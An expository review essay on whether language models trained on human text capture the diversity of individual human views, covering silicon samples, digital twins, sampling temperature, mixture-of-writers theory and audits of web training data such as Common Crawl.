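# Whether language models trained on human text can capture the variety of individual human minds

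## The claim that a model's answers reflect millions of human minds

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing by a great many people, including books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. Some researchers have therefore argued that a model's answers carry information about how people think, and that scientists could learn about human minds by questioning the model. A separate question is whether the answers also reflect how people's thinking differs from one person to the next.

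In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues wrote that models learn from vast amounts of human expression, so their own expressions "can indirectly capture" millions of human minds. They had asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to judge several hundred short moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. The sentence about millions of minds comes from a diagram in which they tried to explain what such a result could mean.

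The diagram has four elements: the human mind, human expression, the model's "mind" (quotation marks in the original) and the model's expression. Psychologists cannot observe the human mind directly, so they study its expression, such as speech, behaviour and answers to questions. Training connects human expression to the model, because developers train the model on a mass of human writing and it retains patterns from that writing. The model's expression is the text it produces when someone asks it a question.

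The diagram shows four routes a researcher can take. Route 1, the ordinary method of psychology, is to give people a questionnaire or a scenario. Route 2, also familiar, is to collect what people write of their own accord, for instance on social media. Route 3 is to give the questionnaire to a model, as was done with the paper's moral scenarios. Route 4 is to gather a large body of text that models have generated in many settings and analyse it much as one would analyse tweets.

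Anyone who questions a model to learn about people has to make more inferences than a psychologist with a questionnaire does: from the model's answer to what the model learned in training, from there to the training text, and from the text to the minds of its writers. Information can be lost at each step. Many people write little that ends up in a training collection, and nobody writes down everything they think. Training may also blend many writers' judgements into one that none of them holds. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*, Kurt Gray, one of Dillion's co-authors, described a model's answers as people's responses "somehow averaged in a very opaque way". GPT-3.5 has over 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Dillion and colleagues conceded that nobody can be certain what happens inside such a model while it simulates a participant.

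Their article is much more cautious than its most quotable sentence. Perhaps the most important limit, they wrote, is that any given model "can act as only a single participant". Millions of people may contribute to the text a model learns from, but the model tends to collapse their diverse judgements into one modal opinion, meaning the most common one. They added that models approximate average judgements better than they capture variation, and that psychology needs the variation. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, also took the claim to concern the "modal opinion" of the captured minds.

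The article switches between the most common answer and the average answer, which can differ widely. If 60 out of 100 people choose 1 on a five-point scale and 40 choose 5, the most common answer is 1 and the average is 2.6. A model could match either figure without reproducing the split between the two groups.

The training text also leaves some people out. Dillion and colleagues expected models to do best at general estimates about English speakers in Western countries, who supply most of the text. They held that a model cannot represent the judgements of people whose cultures are absent from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. They noted that even within the United States, most models fail to capture people over 65 and the highly religious.

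They also expected problems wherever intuitions compete. People in their data condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5's answers did not, possibly because the case sets loyalty against sportsmanship. A text generator is also of little use for studying littering or the movement of crowds. They suggested using models to try out rough hypotheses, pilot questionnaire items and check results after collecting human data, and said that evidence from a model should shift a researcher's prior beliefs only slightly.

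In *AI and the transformation of social science research*, published in *Science* in June 2023, Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues argued more boldly that models can represent a vast array of human experiences and perspectives. They suggested that samples of simulated participants could be as diverse as the cultural products from which the models learn. Such samples might even be more varied than the usual human ones, since social scientists often study whoever is easy to recruit. Grossmann and colleagues also hedged, comparing models to the prisoners in Plato's cave because models have only the "shadows" of human experience that culture records. Still, they hoped a model could simulate many different participants, whereas Dillion and colleagues expected it to simulate only one.

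### How a model comes to answer a question

Which of them is closer to the truth depends partly on how a model uses its training text to answer a survey.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When the prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the true continuation more probable. This goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a good continuation of a web forum thread has to fit the goals, personalities and writing styles of the people in it.

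Most people who use a chatbot never deal with a base model, because developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training. In one common method, people judge the model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. Other methods use automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Post-training complicates the claim about millions of minds because, although pretraining draws on everyone who wrote the text, post-training pushes the model towards answers that a company and its raters consider good. In 2023, Grossmann and colleagues worried that developers were tuning models to fit the world that "should be", making them less useful for studying the world as it is.

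A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A researcher who wants simulated respondents usually writes a persona prompt, which describes a person or group, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, and asks the model to answer as them. Many persona prompts together produce a set of simulated respondents, called a silicon sample. If the prompt contains a real person's earlier answers, or an interview with that person, the result is called a digital twin. Argyle, Busby and Gubler, in *AI All The Way Down* (2026), stress that changing a prompt's order or wording can have a sizeable effect on the output even when the meaning stays the same.

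In the last step, sampling, the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities the model has computed for every token in its vocabulary, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that low temperatures sharpen the distribution, so that the most likely token is nearly always drawn, and high temperatures make it more even. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 90%, "unsure" 8% and "disagree" 2%, repeated draws at T = 1 will show roughly those shares. At T = 2 the shares become about 69%, 21% and 10%, and at T = 0.5 the share for "agree" rises to more than 99%.

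A hundred answers drawn from a model can stand in for a hundred respondents only if the model's probabilities match the shares of people who hold each view, and nothing in the sampling step guarantees that. A higher temperature spreads the answers out by a formula that takes no account of who disagrees or why, and it may barely spread them at all. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers drew 20 answers per item and condition at temperatures from 0 to 2. The answers stayed highly stable throughout, as one would expect of a model with nearly all its probability on one response. The researchers concluded that repeated runs reflect noise around a single fixed judgement, while variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. The experiment is no longer possible with some models. OpenRouter (2026),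 a service through which developers reach many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

### Five things that "capture" can mean

"Capture" is an imprecise word for a scientific claim. Argyle and colleagues observe that scholars disagree about silicon samples at least partly because they measure different things, and their choice of measure reflects a view of what a simulation has to get right. A simulation must do more than sound human. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, contrasted the Turing test, in which a machine imitates a single arbitrary person, with experiments that require a representative sample of participants.

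An invented example helps show what such a sample has to get right. Four people answer one question on a scale from 1 to 5, and three simulations try to reproduce their answers.

| | Real answer | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (country) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Omar (country) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lena (city) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tom (city) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
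| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Country average | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| City average | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Simulation A matches only the item mean, the average answer that people give to the question. Simulation B also matches the spread, or how much people's answers differ, which researchers usually measure by the standard deviation, but it reverses the difference between country and city. Simulation C matches the average, the spread and the difference between the groups exactly, but gets all four people's answers wrong. To capture individuals, a simulation would have to give Ruth a 1, Omar a 2, and so on.

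*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) treats a person's answer as the item mean plus that person's deviation from it. Shuffling a set of predictions among the respondents leaves the mean and the spread unchanged but matches each prediction to the wrong person. The paper also reviews 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers. Of these, 35 tested the item mean and nothing more demanding, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. So when a paper reports that a model matches human responses, it most likely means that the model matches the average answer to each question.

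A single question can't show how a person's answers relate to each other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, give the example of a model that correctly estimates support for each of two policies but misses that people who support one tend to oppose the other. Suppose the four people above answer a second question with 5, 4, 2 and 1, so that those who scored low on the first question score high on the second. A simulation that returns 1, 2, 4 and 5 for both questions gets the average and spread of each right but reverses the relation between them. Social scientists use such relations to infer worldviews and cultural values. But even a simulation that reproduces the relations may not be right about any particular person, because the relations stay the same if people swap their complete sets of answers.

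*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of five targets, including whether simulated people make the same mistakes as real ones. When psychologists ask how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, many people answer 27, although a hole has no dirt in it. A model that answers correctly under every persona is therefore a poor simulation of people.

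### Who relies on the claim

A decent match with average answers may be enough for a psychologist trying out a questionnaire. It may also be enough for much of market research, because a company often wants to know only which of several products people would rather buy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes how PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive developed a method that turns a model's free-text reactions into ratings, and how researchers compared the results with 57 surveys about personal-care products. Simulated answers are already common in market research, if the industry's own reports are right. For a 2025 report, the survey company Qualtrics questioned 3,198 market researchers in 14 countries, and 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the past year, according to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*.

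The claim for digital twins is stronger, because each twin represents a real person. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued the startup Simile at $2 billion. Simile makes twins that companies can survey in place of customers. The polling company YouGov (2026) also promotes digital twins.

Pollsters and political campaigns need to know how opinions vary and how groups differ, so a poll that reported only the average voter would be of little use to them. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups that campaigns could question without meeting a voter. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has tested the idea. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and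 are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Some AI developers and researchers care for a different reason. Their systems serve people who disagree about values, and a model built around a single set of values may underrepresent minority views. Williams and colleagues call the effort to avoid this "pluralistic alignment", which means making AI reflect the diverse intentions, norms and beliefs of the world's population. Accurately reproducing the average view does little to achieve this, because the views developers want to preserve are often far from the average.

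## The argument from how language models are trained

The best theoretical reason to expect more than an average opinion from a language model is that it is trained to predict how a text continues, which depends on who wrote it. A forum post that opens with a complaint about property taxes probably continues differently from one that opens with a complaint about landlords. A model that treated both as the work of an average writer would predict both badly.

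### Prediction as a guess about the writer

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express this idea as a formula. They assume that every writer is in some state, made up of emotions, beliefs, goals and so on, which the training text does not label. If we sort those states into kinds of writer, the formula becomes:

P(next | context) = Σ P(writer | context) × P(next | writer, context)

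The context is the text so far. For each kind of writer, the formula multiplies the probability that such a person wrote the context by the probability that such a person would continue it in a particular way. Adding up these products for all kinds of writer (the Σ) gives the probability of that continuation. The claim is that a well-trained model predicts as if it had done this calculation, although nobody programs the calculation into it.

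Suppose 80% of the writers in a collection answer yes to some question with probability 0.9, and the other 20% answer yes with probability 0.1. Without any clue to who wrote a passage, the probability of a yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Then suppose the passage contains a phrase that writers in the second group are four times as likely to use. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood of using the phrase gives 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4. These are equal, so the writer is equally likely to belong to either group, and the probability of a yes falls to 0.5.

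A writer's earlier answers are clues too. The last two rows of the table apply when the writer has already answered one question of this kind and answers within a group are otherwise unrelated.

| What the model has to go on | Chance that the writer is in the first group | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% |
| A phrase four times likelier from the second group | 50% | 50% |
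| The writer has just answered yes | 97% | 88% |
| The writer has just answered no | 31% | 35% |

A model that behaved like this would reproduce the average answer, the distribution of answers, and even the relation between one person's answers to different questions.

Training pushes a model in this direction because of how it scores predictions. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the second row of the table, a model that ignored the clue and stayed at 74% would have an average penalty of 1.19 bits, against 1 bit for a model that moved to 50%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies in the text. Kang and colleagues therefore expect a base model to approach those frequencies, provided that the text is representative, there is enough of it and training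 runs to completion. These are big assumptions, especially that the text is representative.

A model can also learn variety that never shows in its answers. If it gives "yes" a probability of 74% and "no" 26%, software that always picks the likeliest answer will return "yes" every time. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had learned a single opinion. Dillion and colleagues expected a model to act as one participant, while Grossmann and colleagues hoped it could act as many. Both could be right, if one participant describes what a model usually outputs and many describes what it has learned. Post-training may widen the gap between learning and output, since Kang and colleagues argue that it replaces the mixture with one consistent voice.

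### Simulated authors and role play

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each equally likely to have an author of any type, and trained a small neural network to predict them without labels identifying the authors.

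Andreas then had the network generate articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. The network also represented the author's type internally. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state at the fifth token in 98% of new articles. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

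The network's articles contradict each other, so it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes about its toy world. Andreas thinks the same is true of real language models, whose training text comes from people who disagree. On his account, beliefs belong only to the author whose text the model is continuing. It would then make little sense to ask a model for "its" opinion on abortion, unless the prompt or the post-training has already specified who is speaking.

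Andreas claimed only that real models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of what an author believes, wants and intends. The toy encyclopedia was an easy case because it had three sharply different types of author and contained only lists of statements. Real writers don't come in a fixed number of types, and Andreas pointed out that attempts to learn hidden categories from unlabelled data often find the wrong ones. He suggested that labelling even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

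Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to chatbots. They borrowed some of their vocabulary from a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The simulator is the base model together with the software that samples from it, and the simulacra are the characters it produces. Shanahan and colleagues compared the model to a performer in improvised theatre. Unlike an actor who studies one part before going on stage, the model has a range of possible characters, and each line of the conversation rules some of them out.

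Their best illustration is the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person playing honestly picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can play without picking one, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

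The same is true of simulated survey respondents. A researcher who gives a model one persona prompt and asks 50 questions in 50 separate conversations may be getting answers from 50 different characters who all match the description. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from any short list of traits can produce people whose other traits are incompatible. They don't regard this as an error by the model, because real people who share those traits differ too. To get a consistent respondent, a researcher has to add each answer to the prompt before asking the next question.

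AI developers now describe their own products in similar terms. Kauvar of Anthropic wrote in *Circuit Vignette* (2025) that a model learns about a wide variety of characters during pretraining, and that post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. Marks and colleagues based their 2026 account of AI assistants on the same idea, crediting Andreas, Janus and Shanahan among others. One of their examples is a model that, after being trained to use archaic names for birds, also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Since no rule connects bird names with the number of states, the most likely explanation seems to be that the model had learned what else a writer who uses such names would believe. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains assistants' behavior.

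The characters a language model learns from text are not representative of a country's population, which is a problem for anyone hoping to survey the public through a model. According to Marks and colleagues, they include real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. Shanahan and colleagues mention novels and screenplays among the sources of a chatbot's roles.

### From the text back to people

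Even without the fictional characters, the weights in the formula would be shares of the text rather than shares of the population. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example were equally large, but the first group wrote four times as much. It would still have written 80% of the training text, and a perfect model of that text would give a yes a probability of 74%, although only 50% of the people would say yes. More training would not help, because the model would already be predicting the text as well as possible.

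Text can also hide differences between people. Andreas says that a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which leads to words, but a model is trained only on the words. If one guest enjoyed a dinner and another hated it, and both wrote the same polite thank-you note, a model could not tell from the notes which guest enjoyed it.

A defender of simulated respondents can fairly point out that psychologists also see only what people express, and that respondents can be just as polite or evasive in a questionnaire. But a survey asks everyone in the sample the same question, including those who had no plans to say anything about it, whereas the people who wrote the training text chose their own subjects. The gap between what people express and what they think is probably larger for opinions they keep to themselves than for those that people of all kinds like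 to write about.

Behaviour raises a further difficulty because, as Kang and colleagues note, training text records only what its authors said they did or meant to do, and people often fail to do what they intend. The researchers therefore suggest moving the simulated person forward in time and asking what he or she has just done, because people usually describe past actions fairly straightforwardly. This seems a sensible improvement, but the answer is still a simulated report, and people leave things out of their reports.

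Some patterns are also much rarer in text than others. Kang and colleagues use personality as their example. How often a person uses certain words is a simple pattern, visible in nearly everything that person writes. To answer a personality questionnaire in character, a model must learn how those habits relate to one description of the self, such as "talkative". To get the correlation between two questionnaire items right, it must learn how the habits relate to two such descriptions at once, and far fewer passages in the training text show this. Kang and colleagues report that simulated people's answers match human norms well on the whole, but that the correlations between traits are higher than in real people. If they are right about the cause, the relations between a person's answers will be harder to learn than the averages, even for a model that follows the mixture formula as closely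 as its data allow.

Base models are also usually trained on Wikipedia and a great many books, and Kang and colleagues found that they struggle to "unknow" what the person they are simulating would not know. Base models do reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people do. Harding and colleagues had a related worry about testing questionnaires on models, because a model that excels at processing text won't stumble over a confusing question as a person might.

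### How much a prompt reveals about a person

The mixture formula simulates a particular person well only if the context narrows the writers down to someone like that person. In a game of 20 questions, the yes-or-no answers can separate about a million possibilities, but only if each answer halves those that remain. A persona prompt that gives a nurse's age, state and party supplies only a few clues, and some overlap, since a person's state helps predict their party. Kang and colleagues write that any such description "massively underspecifies an individual".

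A short prompt could still be useful for simulating a group. If the model's mixture is accurate, the prompt "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" should leave a spread of characters like the spread among real nurses of that age in Ohio, and repeated sampling should reveal it. The argument from training therefore supports silicon samples more than it supports digital twins made from a few facts. It also suggests that a better twin would need much more text by or about the person. Kang and colleagues recommend long life stories or samples of the person's own conversation. Andreas worried in 2022 that no prompt could hold a person's complete beliefs, desires and intentions, because models at the time could take in only a few thousand tokens at once. Longer prompts ease that restriction, but someone still has to collect the text.

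### Opinions that change after training

Harding and colleagues raised another objection, which adding personal detail would not address. A model captures moral opinion over some past period, but opinion keeps changing, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes on LGBT issues did in the 2000s. They therefore argued that even a model that captured past opinion perfectly would not remove the need for human participants.

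Shanahan and colleagues give a simple example of the problem. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which cannot look anything up, will confidently name France as the champions. A web search or a newer model would correct this error, but these remedies work less well for opinions. News reports can show a model what happened but not how people's views changed in response, and by the time enough people have written about their new views, a pollster could already have asked them. Newer models also learn from old text, so "snapshot" may be the wrong word for a model that mixes views from many years. The bird-name example suggests that a model can partly sort its text by period, so a prompt that makes the date clear may help.

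The objection succeeds against the idea that models could permanently replace human participants, which Harding and colleagues set out to refute. It is much weaker against the claim that a model captured the opinions people held when they wrote the training text. A survey from 2019 is also out of date, but such surveys are still useful to historians.

### Answers to questions that nobody has put to people

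Models would be most valuable where human data don't exist yet, and Harding and colleagues object most sharply to this use. Suppose a researcher gives a model a new moral scenario and gets a surprising judgement. Many people might judge the same way, or the model might have responded to some odd feature of the wording, or the scenario might have been too unlike anything in its training text. Harding and colleagues argue that the researcher can't tell which without asking people. If the judgement isn't surprising, the researcher hasn't learned much from it.

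The best reply appeals to the model's track record. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes reliabilism, the position that scientists may rely on a simulation whose inner workings they don't understand if it has proved accurate often enough. There is some evidence of accuracy. D'Alessandro and Thompson, in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, cite a 2024 study by Lippert and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of a large social psychology experiment as well as human experts did. D'Alessandro also co-wrote the earlier paper with Harding, and the later chapter evaluates the uses of AI in psychology case by case.

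Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that most people would approve of some action, and knows from a model's track record that it predicts approval in 80% of the cases where most people do approve and in 20% of the cases where they don't. If the model predicts approval, her estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%. The higher estimate is a good reason to run the study with people, but it doesn't justify skipping it. Harding and colleagues accept such small updates, but point out that many sources of information can justify a small update without counting as experimental data.

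The two percentages in the example have to come from cases like the new one, but for a novel scenario the track record contains no similar cases. Flórez Sánchez also describes critics who want to know how a model arrives at its answers, since a flawed procedure can produce correct results for a while. The track-record reply seems good enough for new questions of a familiar type, such as another item in a long series of attitude surveys, but weak for the discoveries that would establish a psychologist's reputation.

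### Similar wording and similar meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect language models to fail on new questions. Machine learning works best on new data that resemble the training data. Language models receive text as sequences of tokens, so the researchers expect them to do well on sequences that resemble familiar ones. The researchers see no guarantee that a model will respond similarly to scenarios with similar meanings, or differently to scenarios with different meanings. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" is quite different from cutting it off "to shave him", although the wording differs by one letter. When the researchers reworded moral scenarios in this way, the ratings from all four models they tested changed less than people's ratings did.

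One can accept that result without accepting the general principle. Predicting text often requires attention to small differences in wording, because a story about shaming an elder continues differently from a story about shaving one. Andreas describes a 2022 OpenAI model that was given a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat wrongly expect the ball to land first.

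Schröder's own results also varied from model to model. Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of it trained further on data from psychology experiments, reacted more to the rewording than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did. Such differences would be hard to explain if language models simply generalised by wording. Schröder and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models make the classic mistakes with negations and opposites less often. All four models date from 2024 or earlier or build on one that does, so experiments have yet to establish how large the problem is in current models. But a model that understood every scenario perfectly might still judge a scenario differently from a person, especially if the person would have misread it.

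### The claim of a mathematical impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more sweeping objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to have proved that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the proof and explains why he thinks it fails in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

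The proof starts with a learner that receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour. The learner has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour for new situations noticeably more often than random guessing would. The claim is that no learner can meet even this low standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which concerns strings of ones and zeros, each labeled one or zero. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to decide which. A learner that could handle the original task could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because it would find a program that does better than chance whenever one exists. Computer scientists have shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given the usual assumption that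 the hardest problems of this class have no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner can exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the strings need not resemble human behaviour at all. A learner might do well on examples of what people do and still fail on arbitrary strings, in which case the argument doesn't hold. The proof does work for a learner that must handle any data a computer can efficiently generate, but imitating people doesn't require such a learner. The proof's reasoning would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that programs have classified successfully since 2012.

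One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that one would then have to show that these unlearnable cases are interesting in themselves. They are not interesting for surveys, since pollsters don't ask people to encrypt messages. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Schröder and colleagues cite the proof as a reason to believe that some inputs must exist on which models fail to respond like people. Their own experiment shows that such inputs exist, but researchers need to know how common they are among the questions worth asking, which cannot be learned from a proof of this kind.

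### The links that hold

The step from the training text to the base model has the best support of all the steps between people's minds and a model's answer. Kang and colleagues had base models from the Mistral and Qwen families continue Reddit threads and people's conversations with chatbots, then compared the results with what people had written. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means two collections of text are indistinguishable. The measure compares whole collections, so the score would be the same if every continuation were matched to the wrong person.

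The step from a prompt to one particular person holds only when the prompt contains a lot about that person. The step from the text to the minds of the people who wrote it depends on the subject and on how freely they write about it. Unlike these two, the step from the text to a population could in principle be repaired by reweighting. If researchers knew that one group had written four times as much per head as another, they could correct the 74% in the example to 50%. For a real model, they would first have to find out who wrote its training text.

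## Audits of the training text: whose writing the models learn from

*Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how developers of newer commercial models withhold even the general composition of their training text. Auditors therefore work with public collections, especially Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. The archive goes back to 2008, and a new crawl of more than two billion pages appears about once a month. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 learned from filtered versions of the archive.

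### Languages and writers in the crawl

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, and Arabic was the main language of less than 1%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column divides the Common Crawl share by the speaker share.

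| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Per speaker, Japanese has about 22 times as many pages as Arabic. The low figure for Chinese may reflect the crawl more than how much Chinese speakers write. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Chinese accounts for 19% of all web pages and English for 20%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) counts websites rather than pages and puts English at 49.5%. The crawl's own shares matter most for language models, since a model can't learn from pages that nobody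 collected.

A model may train on plenty of pages in a language and still learn little about what its speakers think. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examined FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of mostly non-English web pages, and found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen ones. The share for Chinese was only 0.2%, because there is so much other Chinese text.

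People who are offline write almost none of the text that models learn from. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put their number at about 2.2 billion in 2025. A model can still learn about them from what others write, but according to *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), text about a group is more likely to contain stereotypes than text from the group.

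Most internet users write little in public. When the Pew Research Center studied American adults on Twitter in 2021, the most active quarter of users had produced 97% of the tweets. Common Crawl probably also misses much everyday conversation because, according to Pew, it collects only publicly accessible pages, which leaves out many that require a login or payment.

Much of what remains is not personal writing. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page about their creator, and about three-quarters belonged to organisations. A roofing company's website can teach a model a lot about gutters without revealing its roofers' political views.

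### Pages written by AI

A growing share of the web comes from language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of them. Many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be representative.

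Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated a much higher share. They put it at 24% of pages in all languages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. They also used Open Pangram, but they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They also corrected for the detector's errors, including AI text that it misses, while Pew counted only the pages it flagged. The correction depends on how closely the researchers' test texts resemble the web, so the exact level is uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise.

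AI text has increased most on the least connected sites, which include those of small businesses and local organisations as well as personal pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 27.5% of pages on these sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected sites. These are the kinds of site where a model might otherwise have learned from people who don't write for a living.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question, but AI writes a quarter of the pages about it and always takes the majority side. The pages would then split 70 to 30. The real effect may be smaller, because a person who asks a chatbot to polish a blog post can still decide what the post argues. But a model trained on such pages learns partly from earlier models, so it would be a mistake to count the AI-written pages as additional human minds.

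### How developers turn a crawl into training text

Before training a model, developers collect web pages, remove duplicates, discard pages that look poor and decide how often each source appears in the training text. They make these decisions mainly to build a more capable model, and few of them have anything to do with representing a population.

Collection already leaves out some people's writing because site owners can ask crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024. Developers can keep using the old copies but will find it harder to learn how those sites' writers have since changed their minds.

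Removing duplicates keeps a model from memorising text that appears on thousands of pages, but it also discards evidence of how common an opinion is. If a website publishes 1,000 letters about a new road on separate pages, and 900 are copies of one form letter in favour while 100 are individually written letters against, removing duplicates leaves one letter in favour and 100 against. That may help a model meant to answer questions about roads, but it badly distorts the data for one meant to reproduce public opinion.

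Developers next filter the text with simple rules, such as minimum lengths and limits on repetition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that started with 245 billion raw pages. Its developers found that a widely used set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in their scientific, programming and mathematical web text, so they built separate filters for different subjects. Because developers constantly test their models on mathematics, they have much more reason to notice missing mathematical text than a shortage of opinions from rural areas.

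Many developers then use a quality classifier, a small program that scores pages by their resemblance to examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples were books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores.

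The differences were modest. With other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Such a filter may therefore remove more of the personal writing that shows how individuals differ. The classifier also gave reliable and unreliable news sources similar scores, so its scores had little to do with accuracy.

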